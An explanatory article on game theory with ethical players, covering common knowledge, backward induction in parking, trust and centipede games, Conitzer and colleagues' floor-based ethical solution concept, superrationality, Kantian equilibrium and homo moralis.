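# Common knowledge of ethical behaviour in game theory, and what to do when it fails

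## What does it mean for ethical behaviour to be common knowledge?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Game theorists call the participants players. They describe a game by listing the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff from each possible outcome. A payoff is a number, and higher is better. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use such games to ask when people will cooperate. Their answers are usually pessimistic, because they usually assume that each player cares only about their own payoff.

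Some researchers have therefore analysed games among ethical players. An ethical player follows a stated moral rule, such as not betraying someone's trust, even when breaking it would increase their own material payoff, whereas a selfish player maximises only that payoff. Assuming that players are ethical is often not enough to predict cooperation, so many of these analyses also assume that the players' ethical behaviour is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. That is a lot to assume about strangers, so it matters how much of it a given game needs.

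### The parking game

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues, describes a game between two drivers. Player 1 is waiting for a parking spot and blocking player 2, who is behind. If player 1 keeps waiting, the payoffs are (3, 0), meaning 3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. If player 1 moves aside, player 2 can either pass, which gives (4, 1), or steal the spot, which gives (0, 3). The game can be drawn as a game tree, with a fork for each decision and a pair of payoffs at the end of each path.

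The standard way to solve a game tree is backward induction, which starts from the last decisions and works towards the first. Player 2 decides last here and gets 3 by stealing and 1 by passing, so a selfish player 2 steals. Player 1 foresees this and knows that player 1 would get 0 by moving aside and 3 by waiting. Player 1 therefore waits, and the result is (3, 0).

Both drivers would prefer (4, 1). Being able to steal makes player 2 worse off. If player 2 could only pass, player 1 would move aside, and player 2 would get 1 instead of 0.

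Backward induction is a solution concept, a rule for determining which outcomes of a game to expect, given assumptions about the players. One can read a solution concept as advice or as a forecast, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out. The two readings differ when the players don't fit the concept's assumptions. The standard concepts assume that each player pursues only their own utility, according to Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), whose paper has the same title as the slides. Under a solution concept for ethical players, player 2 passes, so player 1 moves aside and the result is (4, 1).

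People do not reliably play the selfish solution. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the trust game, which is closely related to the parking game. Player 1 starts with, say, $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and gives it to player 2, who may return any amount to player 1. Under backward induction, player 2 returns nothing, so player 1 hands over nothing. In experiments, people generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that faulty reasoning is the main cause, since the game is so simple, and suggest that many people think it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them. This explains why player 2 returns money, but player 1's generosity also requires an expectation that player 2 will behave well.

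### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, but each student may think that nobody else does. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again. The remark tells the students nothing new about the instructor, but it makes the fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

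The formal definition follows the same steps. Write K(E) for "every player knows E". Then E is common knowledge when all of the following hold:

E, K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))), …

Common belief has the same structure as common knowledge, with "is certain of" in place of "knows". Unlike common knowledge, it can be false, because a whole group can be certain of something untrue. If player 1 is wrongly certain that player 2 is decent, player 1 moves aside and gets 0. Weaker versions require only a high enough probability at each level.

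Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, which nobody can hold in mind, so people seem to recognise it by a shortcut. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos in which two people learn of the same event, such as a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or separately. They asked whether one could justifiably credit the two with a belief nested 18 levels deep. 89.5% of participants agreed when the event was public, and 17.5% agreed when each witness saw it privately. The second figure should have been zero, so people sometimes see common knowledge where there is none.

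Most participants, then, inferred every level of belief about each other's beliefs from a public event in one step. Common knowledge of ethics is harder to establish this way, because two people cannot observe each other's scruples as they can watch a cup fall over together. They would have to rely on conduct, reputation or a shared upbringing, all of which leave more room for doubt.

### What standard theory assumes about rationality

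Game theorists call a player rational if they maximise their expected utility, given their beliefs about the other players. That utility can include other people's welfare, so a rational player need not be selfish. Rationality amounts to selfishness only when the game's payoffs are material and the player cares only about their own.

Game theorists often assume that players are rational and that this is common knowledge, or at least common belief. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Rational players avoid such actions. If everyone knows this, they can rule out those actions, and other actions may then be dominated in the smaller game that remains. Common belief in rationality lets them repeat this step until no dominated actions remain. In many games several outcomes survive, so the implications of the assumption are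 fairly modest.

The prisoner's dilemma needs only the first round. Two players choose at the same time, each without seeing the other's choice:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated for a selfish player, so two selfish players defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Neither needs to know anything about the other to reach this result, as long as neither thinks their own choice will influence the other's.

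The best-known solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that Nash equilibrium can rest on much less than common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality or of their strategies, though theorists had often written as if it required such knowledge. They first observed that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know that the others are rational.

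Their main results concern players who are unsure what the others will do and hold conjectures, which are probabilities over the others' actions. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know the two conjectures. This result does not require common knowledge. With three or more players, the conjectures must be common knowledge, but the payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. The players must also share a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

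These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Knowing what another player will do, or even what another player thinks, is a strong requirement, and critics have asked where players in a one-off simultaneous game would get such knowledge. Still, the result changed minds, including those of Aumann and Brandenburger, who had each written earlier that the model of a game must be common knowledge and who withdrew the claim in this paper.

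It is harder to say how much knowledge backward induction requires. In a game of two moves, the first player only has to predict one reply. In the centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game or letting it continue. If there are four moves, the first player must predict the second player's reply, which depends on what the second player expects at the third move, which in turn depends on what the first player is expected to predict about the fourth. The first player therefore relies on the second knowing that the first is rational, and knowing that the first knows the second is rational. Longer games require more levels of this knowledge.

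More knowledge can also cause problems. Suppose that rationality is common knowledge and that, by backward induction, the first player should stop at once. If the first player goes on instead, the second may conclude that the first is not rational, and the original prediction about later moves then loses its support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction solution depends on how players revise their beliefs after such a surprise. It does if they still expect rational play from that point on, whatever has happened before. The parking game avoids this problem because a selfish player 2, even if baffled to see player 1 move aside, gets 3 from stealing and 1 from passing whatever the explanation.

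### What common knowledge of ethics contains

The statement "it is common knowledge that the players are ethical" combines three separate issues: which moral rule applies, whether each player follows it, and whether each player is sure that the others follow it, sure that the others are sure of this, and so on.

Knowing that a player is ethical is not enough to predict what they will do, because players who could fairly be called ethical may follow different rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's rule might be to maximise the sum of the payoffs. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 4. If the other player defects, cooperating gives a total of 4 and defecting gives 2. This player therefore cooperates whatever the other does, and is an unconditional ethical player. Another player's rule might be never to exploit someone who cooperates, with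 no duty to let themselves be exploited. That player cooperates only if the other is likely enough to cooperate, and is a conditional ethical player.

In the parking game, player 1 needs to know only two things about player 2: that the rule forbids stealing the spot from someone who has moved aside, and that player 2 follows it. Moving aside is then worth 4 to player 1, and waiting is worth 3. Player 2 moves last and can see what player 1 has done, so it doesn't matter whether player 2 thinks player 1 is ethical, selfish or careless. Player 1 doesn't need to be ethical either, because a selfish player 1 who is sure that player 2 follows the rule will move aside to gain the extra point.

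This depends on how the rule is worded. Conitzer and colleagues describe betrayal as a wrong against someone who knowingly gave the other person the chance to benefit them both. If player 2's rule protects only people who knew what they were risking, player 2 has to judge whether player 1 knew, and player 1 has to predict that judgement. A rule based only on what player 1 did avoids this extra layer of reasoning.

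Someone who believes in keeping promises may still break one if she has to act first and doubts that the other person will follow through. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Claudia and Laura have exchanged promises, and Claudia must perform first. Claudia believes in keeping promises, but she suspects that Laura will see no reason to keep hers once she has had the benefit. So Claudia doesn't keep her promise, Laura then doesn't keep hers, and both do worse than if they had kept their word.

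When the players move at the same time, their beliefs about each other's beliefs matter. Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma as conditional ethical players, and each knows that the other is one. But Bob wrongly thinks Ann believes he is selfish. He reasons that she expects him to defect and will defect to protect herself, so he defects too. Ann doesn't know about his mistake, so she cooperates and gets 0, while Bob gets 4. Bob has exploited Ann without meaning to, even though each knew the other was ethical.

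Cooperation can still fail after Bob's belief is corrected. Suppose he now knows that Ann thinks he is ethical, but Ann does not know that he knows this. She expects him to reason as before and defect, so she defects too. This time Bob cooperates and gets 0. However many levels of belief the two get right, the same mistake at the next level can still lead one of them to defect. Common knowledge rules out the mistake at every level. Unconditional ethical players avoid the problem because they cooperate whatever they believe about each other.

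Even common knowledge does not guarantee cooperation between conditional players. If Ann and Bob each expect the other to defect, their rule allows both to defect, and if they do, both expectations are correct. Their ethics turns the dilemma into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, in which both get 3 or both get 1, and they still need a reason to expect the better outcome.

Many actual norms seem to be conditional in this way. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people comply with a social norm only if they expect enough others to comply and believe that enough others expect compliance. What counts as enough varies from person to person, so a group can share a norm, and mostly approve of it, and still fail to act on it.

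## How does a solution concept for ethical players work?

A solution concept for ethical players needs a rule that determines what the players owe each other in any game, based on the game tree and its payoffs. A rule written just for the parking game, such as not taking the spot of someone who has just moved aside for you, doesn't apply to other games. Letchford, Conitzer and Jain proposed such a solution concept in *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2008), and Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues outlined it in their 2017 paper.

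As described in 2017, the procedure starts with ordinary backward induction, in which each player cares only about their own payoff. The result then changes the players' preferences. Each player now wants the other to get at least as much as in that result, provided they also get at least as much themselves. Backward induction with the new preferences may give a new result, which changes the preferences again. The process repeats until the result stays the same.

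The payoffs in the latest solution therefore act as floors. Suppose that solution gave player 1 a payoff of a and player 2 a payoff of b, and it is now player 2's turn. He looks at the payoffs (x, y) that each of his moves would lead to.

- If some moves lead to x ≥ a and y ≥ b, he picks the one among them with the highest y.
- If no move does, he is free of the obligation to protect player 1's floor.

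Player 1 follows the same rule with the roles reversed. Conitzer and colleagues don't specify what a player does once free of the obligation. The simplest assumption is that he maximises his own payoff, though the trust game below gives a reason to doubt it.

### The parking game

The selfish solution of the parking game is (3, 0), so the floors are 3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. If player 1 moves aside, player 2 can steal or pass. Stealing leads to (0, 3), which puts player 1 below her floor. Passing leads to (4, 1), which meets both floors, so player 2 passes. Player 1 therefore gets 4 by moving aside and 3 by waiting, so she moves aside, and the new solution is (4, 1).

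The floors rise to 4 and 1. Passing still meets both and stealing still doesn't, so the solution stays at (4, 1) and the procedure stops.

Player 2 gives up 2 points by passing instead of stealing, but he still does better than the 0 he would have got if player 1 had expected him to steal. The rule never requires him to accept less than his share of the previous solution, so it is much less demanding than a duty to maximise the sum of the payoffs.

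### The trust game

Conitzer and colleagues also draw a small version of the trust game. Player 1 can give only $0, $50 or $100 of her $100, and player 2 can return only multiples of $100 from the tripled gift. These are the possible results:

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 returns $0 | Returns $100 | Returns $200 | Returns $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$0** | 100, 0 | – | – | – |
| **$50** | 50, 150 | 150, 50 | – | – |
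| **$100** | 0, 300 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 300, 0 |

The selfish solution, in which neither player gives anything, is (100, 0).

With floors of 100 and 0, player 2 must return at least what player 1 gave, so that she ends up with at least the $100 she started with. If she gave $50, he has to return $100, the smallest amount available to him that covers her gift. If she gave $100, returning $100 is enough. Player 1 therefore ends up with $150 if she gives half her money and $100 if she gives all of it, so she gives half, and the solution is (150, 50).

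Now the floors are 150 and 50. If player 1 gives everything, returning $100 is no longer enough, because it would leave her with $100 when she could have had $150. Returning $300 would leave player 2 with nothing, which is below his floor, so he returns $200. Player 1 therefore gives everything, and the solution is (200, 100). With floors of 200 and 100, player 2 still returns $200 after a full gift, so the procedure stops.

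| Floors | Player 2 returns after $50 | Player 2 returns after $100 | Player 1 gives | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | $0 | $0 | $0 | 100, 0 |
| 100, 0 | $100 | $100 | $50 | 150, 50 |
| 150, 50 | $100 | $200 | $100 | 200, 100 |
| 200, 100 | No return meets both floors | $200 | $100 | 200, 100 |

The last row has an odd implication if player 1 gives only $50. Player 2 then cannot bring her up to $200, so the final floors no longer bind him. If he maximises his own payoff, he keeps the whole $150 and she ends up with $50. That looks like a plain betrayal, because she took a risk that could have benefited them both. It would make more sense for the floors from earlier rounds to apply whenever the latest ones are out of reach, in which case he returns $100. The solution is (200, 100) either way, but the two versions differ on what player 2 should do when player 1 has been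 cautious.

The split between the players also depends on the increments in which player 2 can return money. Suppose he can return multiples of $50 instead of $100. With floors of 100 and 0, he can now return exactly what player 1 gave, so she ends up with $100 whether she gives $0, $50 or $100. If she breaks the tie by keeping her money, the procedure stops at (100, 0) and nobody gains. If she breaks it in player 2's favour, she gives everything, he returns $100, and the procedure stops at (100, 200), with the entire gain going to player 2.

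So the even division of the gain in the $100 version, where each player ends up $100 better off, results from the coarse steps, not the ethical rule. The rule protects a trusting player against loss but doesn't require players to share profits fairly. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, player 2 receives $150 and returns $75. If he could return any amount, the procedure would never require him to return more than $50.

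### Does the procedure always stop, and at a good outcome?

Under this rule, each new solution gives both players at least as much as the last. The previous outcome is still in the tree, and it meets both floors. At every fork on the way to it, the player to move can stay on that path, and will leave it only for another outcome that meets both floors. The procedure must also stop, because a finite game has finitely many outcomes and the payoffs can't keep rising.

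The other result is about efficiency. If no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes, the procedure never stops at an outcome while the tree contains another that is better for both players. If it did, the paths to the two outcomes would part at some fork. The branch towards the better outcome contains at least one outcome that meets both floors, so play along that branch would end in such an outcome. Because there are no ties, that outcome would give the player choosing at the fork more than the one where the procedure stopped. That player would take the branch, so the procedure would not have stopped.

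This argument fails when there are ties, as in the $50 version of the trust game. Player 1 gets $100 whatever she does, so she gains nothing by moving away from (100, 0), even though (100, 200) is better for player 2 and no worse for her.

### Why altruism in the payoffs is not enough

Economists have a simpler way to model a player who cares about others. They add some of the other player's payoff to that player's own. Suppose player 2 in the parking game values each point player 1 gets as much as w points of his own. Passing is then worth 1 + 4w to him and stealing is worth 3. He passes if w is greater than ½, and ordinary backward induction then leads to (4, 1) without floors or repeated rounds.

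This works for one game, but it makes player 2 ignore what player 1 gave up. Suppose player 1 is about to be fined for blocking the road, so waiting now gives (−1, 0), while the other payoffs stay the same. A selfish player 1 moves aside, because she gets 0 instead of −1 even if player 2 steals the spot. The selfish solution is (0, 3), and these payoffs become the floors. Passing would leave player 2 with 1, below his floor of 3, so he steals, and the procedure stops there.

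An ethical player 2 therefore passes in the original game and steals in this one, although he chooses between (0, 3) and (4, 1) both times. Player 1 gave up a certain 3 points by moving aside in the original game, but in this one she gave up nothing and would have moved aside for anyone. An altruistic player 2 does the same in both games, whatever the value of w, as does a player with any other preference that depends only on the final payoffs.

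Conitzer and colleagues set out to capture betrayal, in which the person who took the risk ends up significantly hurt. Some people will reasonably think that player 2 should pass in both games, since he could give player 1 four points by giving up two, but that view is about generosity. Whether player 1 has been hurt depends on what she would otherwise have had, and finding that out means solving the game. Conitzer and colleagues therefore conclude that the moral assessment has to happen while the game is being solved.

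Since each endpoint of a game tree has its own history, one could instead subtract a guilt penalty of more than 2 from player 2's payoff at the endpoint where he steals. Ordinary backward induction would then give (4, 1), but someone has to decide where the penalties go. The theft deserves a penalty when waiting was worth 3 to player 1 and none when it was worth −1. In the trust game, keeping $200 of the $300 is acceptable if player 1 could otherwise have had only $100, and wrong if she could have had $150. One has to reach these verdicts by some other means, such as Letchford and colleagues' procedure, before writing them into the payoffs.

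Caring about a common goal can also fail because a small difference between the agents' interests can ruin the result. In the talk *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes two agents who each supply part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The lower choice determines the overall quality. Both agents care mostly about overall quality, but each has a slight incentive to be the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. If one drops to 90, that agent gets 112 and the other gets 90. The same temptation exists at every quality above 0, so the only stable pair of choices is for both to supply quality 0, which gives them 11 each.

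### Where common knowledge enters

Common knowledge matters in every round of the procedure, although Conitzer and colleagues do not discuss it in their description. Each round changes both players' preferences and then uses backward induction, which assumes that each player can predict what the other will do with those new preferences.

The parking game still requires only one level of knowledge about ethics, which is that player 1 knows player 2 follows the rule. Player 2 can see from the game tree that waiting was worth 3 to her.

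The trust game requires the players to know more about each other because of the $150 floor. Player 2 owes player 1 $200 after a full gift because she could have had $150 by giving half. But she could have counted on that $150 only if she knew that he was ethical. If she had thought he was selfish, she would have expected to lose $50 by giving half, and the best she could have expected was the $100 she already had. In that case, he would owe her $100. His debt therefore depends on what she believed about him, so to know how much he owes, he has to know that she knew he was ethical. She in turn has to know that he knows this, or she can't be sure of getting $200 back.

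Each further round repeats the argument and adds levels in the same way. Any finite game needs a limited number of rounds, but longer games can need more. Common knowledge of ethics covers all of these games, which no fixed number of levels does.

The trust game also allows a less demanding reading. Player 2 could work out the final floors from the tree and treat the result as a fixed instruction to return $200 after a full gift. He would follow it whatever he thought player 1 had believed. Since he moves last, player 1 needs to know only that he follows the instruction, and the extra levels of knowledge are unnecessary. But the instruction is harder to justify. A player 2 who knows that player 1 thought him selfish, and gave him the money by mistake, would still have to return $200 on the ground that she could have had $150, though she had no reason to expect it.

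In longer games, players may need several levels of knowledge even if they treat the rule as a fixed instruction. Take a centipede game with four moves and these payoffs:

| Player 1 stops at move 1 | Player 2 stops at move 2 | Player 1 stops at move 3 | Player 2 stops at move 4 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 5, 3 |

Selfish players stop at once, which gives (1, 0). With floors of 1 and 0, player 2 is not allowed to stop at move 2, because player 1 would get 0. Player 1 therefore continues at move 1 and stops at move 3, which gives (3, 1). With floors of 3 and 1, player 2 is not allowed to stop at move 4 either, because player 1 would get 2. So nobody stops, and the procedure ends at (5, 3).

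At move 2, under the final floors, player 2 can stop and get 2. If he continues, he gets 3 if player 1 also continues, but only 1 if she stops at move 3. She will continue only if she is confident that he won't stop at move 4, so he has to be confident that she knows he is ethical. If he doubts it, he expects no move to meet the final floors of 5 and 3, and he may feel free to stop. So at move 1, player 1 has to worry about whether he doubts that she knows he is ethical.

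If the earlier floors still apply when the latest ones cannot be met, player 2 must not stop at move 2, however pessimistic he is, because stopping would put player 1 below 1 and continuing would give at least (3, 1). Player 1 can then continue safely at the first move as long as she knows that he follows the rule. Players therefore need less knowledge under a rule with fallback obligations than under one that lapses when its main demand becomes impossible.

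Player 1 also risks more as the procedure goes on. In the trust game, she risks nothing at (100, 0), $50 to gain $50 at (150, 50), and all of her $100 to gain another $100 at (200, 100). In the parking game, she risks 3 points to gain 1. These risks don't affect the solution, because the procedure assumes every player is ethical. If player 2 turns out to be selfish, player 1 loses whatever she risked. In the same talk, Conitzer asks whether giving AI agents ethics would be a genuine solution or wishful thinking. For player 1, the answer depends on how likely player 2 is to really have those ethics.

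### Limits of the concept

Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the concept covers only two-player games of perfect information, such as chess, in which the players can always see the full current state. They propose further research to extend it to more players and to games of imperfect information, such as poker, in which players hide their cards.

It isn't obvious how the rule should work with three players, because a player may reach a point where he can protect either of the other two but not both. The two-player rule doesn't determine which one he should protect.

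The restriction to perfect information rules out the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since neither player can see the other's choice. The procedure works if player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. The selfish solution is still mutual defection, so each player's floor is 1. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 does too, because his defecting would leave her with 0. If she defects, he also defects, because cooperating would leave him with 0. Player 1 therefore cooperates, and both players get 3.

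If the players move at the same time, neither can check whether the other has cooperated. If player 2 applied the rule to his guess about player 1's move, he would cooperate if he expected her to cooperate and defect if he expected her to defect. He would then be a conditional ethical player and face the same coordination problem as Ann and Bob.

Perfect information also rules out doubt about the players themselves. One can model such doubt by adding a chance event at the start of the game that makes player 2 either ethical or selfish. If only player 2 sees the result, player 1 no longer knows the full state of the game, so the solution concept doesn't cover it. Player 1 therefore can't use the concept as it stands to decide what to do if she thinks there is, say, an 80% chance that player 2 is ethical.

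The concept also addresses only one moral concern, which is protecting people from being made worse off through their own trust. The floors do this. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, people judge an act by its setting as well as its consequences. They ask whether it was unfair or ungrateful, whether it broke a promise or let down a loyal friend, and whether the person affected deserved it. They also disagree about which of these matter most. These other concerns would need other solution concepts.

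Some moral distinctions don't appear in a game tree. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill a different person. One person loses 100 in either case. Many people think it is wrong to divert the train, because that would be doing harm rather than merely allowing it, but the names of the actions are not formally part of the tree. The slides by Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues give the same tree a second set of labels, in which player 1 chooses between saving their own patient and saving someone else's. The tree doesn't show player 1's relationship to the patient either, though it is the morally relevant fact in this version.

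Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision point as the passive one, so that a solution concept could treat doing and allowing differently. Accounting for what people deserve may require a similar addition to the game, but only where desert depends on something outside the game, such as a past criminal conviction. If it depends on what players did earlier in the game, such a concept might already account for it, since the game tree includes those earlier moves.

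The wording of a dilemma is harder to deal with, because people often judge the same situation differently depending on how it is described. Conitzer and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict human moral judgements has to reproduce these inconsistencies, while one meant to give coherent judgements may have to avoid them. They also propose training a machine-learning classifier on people's moral judgements, with the solution concept's verdict as one of its inputs. The classifier could help researchers find moral considerations that the solution concept leaves out.

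## Which other solution concepts assume ethical players, and do they all need common knowledge?

Letchford and colleagues' procedure applies only to games in which each player sees what the other has done, so it doesn't cover the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but four other ideas do. In superrationality, Kantian equilibrium and homo moralis, a player asks what would happen if both players acted alike. In fairness equilibrium, a player returns the kindness or unkindness she expects from the other. The four ideas differ greatly in what a player must believe about the other. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

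### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality in 1983. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choices and payoffs, so if reasoning alone determines the right choice, two perfect reasoners must reach the same answer. They either both cooperate or both defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both cooperate.

A superrational player maximises only her own payoff, so she isn't ethical in any ordinary sense. She differs from a standard selfish player only in ignoring outcomes where she and the other player choose differently, because she thinks they cannot happen. The standard player holds the other's choice fixed while considering her own, and finds that defecting always adds a point. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017), superrationality requires players who are aware of their own rationality, have common knowledge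 of it, and take into account that the other is reasoning in exactly the same way.

Suppose she is less sure, and gives probability s to his reasoning the way she does. If he doesn't, she expects him to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if s is at least 1/3. The threshold is the same if she expects him to cooperate when he doesn't reason the way she does.

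Hofstadter's argument works only for symmetric games. Fourny extends it to other games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The extension repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player less than she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where someone gets 0. Among the outcomes that remain, cooperating guarantees 3, which removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. In some games no outcome survives. Otherwise exactly one does, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

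This requires more than common knowledge of rationality. The players must be rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, including those that never occur. Fourny points out that they need only believe this. Someone who thinks everyone can predict what she will do is less likely to betray people, whether or not she is right. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, finds the reasoning implausible for real people, who in experiments do not always complete even two rounds of a simpler kind of elimination.

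The same reasoning applies to the parking game. Fourny quotes a maxim of the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, which amounts to never doing what others would have prevented if they had foreseen it. The maxim forbids stealing the spot, because player 1 would have waited if she had foreseen the theft, and player 2 could not then have stolen it. It allows stealing in the version where player 1 faces a fine for waiting, because she would have moved aside anyway. Letchford and colleagues' floors lead to the same conclusions in both versions.

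### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer starts from the question "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2019) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as one in which everyone takes the same action, and each player prefers this to everyone taking any other single action. The name refers to Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could will everyone to follow. Each player considers only her own payoff, so this is not altruism. In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates because she prefers the 3 she gets if both cooperate to the 1 she gets if both defect.

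She won't always cooperate with certainty if she can randomise. Suppose a lone defector gets 10 instead of 4. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Each then expects about 3.67, compared with 3 from certain cooperation, because the chance of getting 10 outweighs the risk for both players.

Roemer proves that the result is efficient in any game where each player always does better when the others contribute more. Suppose another set of contributions made someone better off and nobody worse off. The player who contributes most in that set would do at least as well if everyone else matched her. She would then prefer everyone to contribute her amount, which contradicts the assumption that she most wanted everyone to contribute the equilibrium amount.

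When players have different preferences, they may not agree on one amount for everyone. Roemer proposes that each person fishing in a shared lake ask whether she would like everyone to change their fishing time by the same percentage. If hunters split their catch equally, each asks whether she would like everyone to change their hunting time by the same number of hours. In both cases, the result is efficient if nobody wants such a change. Roemer thinks many people ask the simple Kantian question, but he does not think these versions come naturally, and he offers them as advice to communities.

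A player can find the Kantian action without knowing anything about the others' ethics, but that doesn't tell her whether to take it. Roemer says that people need trust, built up from experience or social convention, and accepts that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of a truly one-off game. Kantian equilibrium therefore explains how people who trust each other can settle on an action, but not why strangers should trust each other.

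### Homo moralis

Roemer's Kantian ignores what the other player will actually do, whereas a selfish player thinks of nothing else. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe players in between. Write k for a player's degree of morality, from 0 to 1. Her utility is

(1 − k) × (her actual payoff) + k × (her payoff if both acted as she does).

At k = 0 she is selfish, and at k = 1 she cares only about what would be best for her if both did it. In the prisoner's dilemma, her utility is:

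| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 | 3k |
| **She defects** | 4 − 3k | 1 |

If the other player defects, for example, her actual payoff from cooperating is 0, but it would be 3 if both cooperated, which gives 3k. In both columns, cooperating is better than defecting by 3k − 1, so she cooperates whenever k is at least 1/3, whatever she expects the other player to do.

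Such a player can decide what to do without knowing whether the other player is ethical, let alone having common knowledge of it. But the good outcome still requires both players to be like her. If she meets a selfish player, she gets 0 and he gets 4, and her utility gives her no reason to act differently.

Istrate writes that homo moralis acts selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma at every degree of morality below 1, but the threshold is much lower under Alger and Weibull's formula.

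#### When expectations matter again

Her indifference to what the other player does comes from the particular payoffs. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 point whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 4) or defects (0 instead of 1). When these two reductions differ, her choice can depend on what she expects the other player to do.

Suppose a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0. Cooperating now loses a player 1 point against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. She needs a k of at least 1/3 to cooperate if she expects the other player to cooperate, and at least 1/2 if she expects the other to defect. Take a player with k = 0.4 who believes the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth 2.4q + 0.6 to her and defecting is worth 1.8q + 1, so she cooperates only if q is at least 2/3.

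The effect can also run the other way. In an example from Alger and Weibull, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. A player therefore gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator, but only 1 by cooperating with a defector. A player with k = 0.4 who can't randomise does the reverse of reciprocating. She defects against someone she expects to cooperate (for a utility of 5.4 rather than 5) and cooperates with someone she expects to defect (3.2 rather than 3). Alger and Weibull let players randomise. A player then cooperates whatever she expects only if k is at least 2/3, and defects whatever she expects only if k is at most 1/4. Two players with k = 0.4 would each cooperate with probability 3/7.

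In the parking game, "both acting alike" means little because one driver is in front and the other behind. Alger and Weibull handle such games by supposing that each person is equally likely to be in either position and chooses a plan for both. If both drivers plan to move aside when in front and pass when behind, each averages 2.5 points. If one of them plans to steal instead of passing, her average rises to 3.5, but if both did so, each would average 1.5. She therefore passes if k is at least 1/2. If she expects the other driver to move aside when in front but steal when behind, she moves aside and passes only if k is at least 5/7, so her choice depends on her expectations here too.

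#### Where the morality comes from

Alger and Weibull derived homo moralis by asking which preferences evolution would favour when nobody can see anyone else's. They found that the stable value of k equals the probability that someone with rare new preferences meets another person who has them. This is 1/2 for siblings who each take their values from one parent at random, 1/4 for half-siblings, and about 0.2 in their example of business graduates who often go into partnership with classmates. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, full siblings would cooperate, but half-siblings and business partners would not. The players don't know each other's preferences, but the model assumes they have correct expectations about the population.

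The evolutionary result is less certain than the arithmetic. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a repair, and shows that the result fails if players may settle on random or asymmetric equilibria. Roemer similarly claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination. *Do Kantians drive others to extinction* (Laslier, 2020) tests this claim with an explicit model of evolution and finds that they don't always do so.

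### Objections to asking "what if everyone did it?"

Critics call this magical thinking. A player who cooperates because mutual cooperation beats mutual defection seems to think that her choice will make the other player cooperate. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, and cites experiments in which they often judged an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. That is a good reason to study such reasoning, but it may be mistaken even though it is common.

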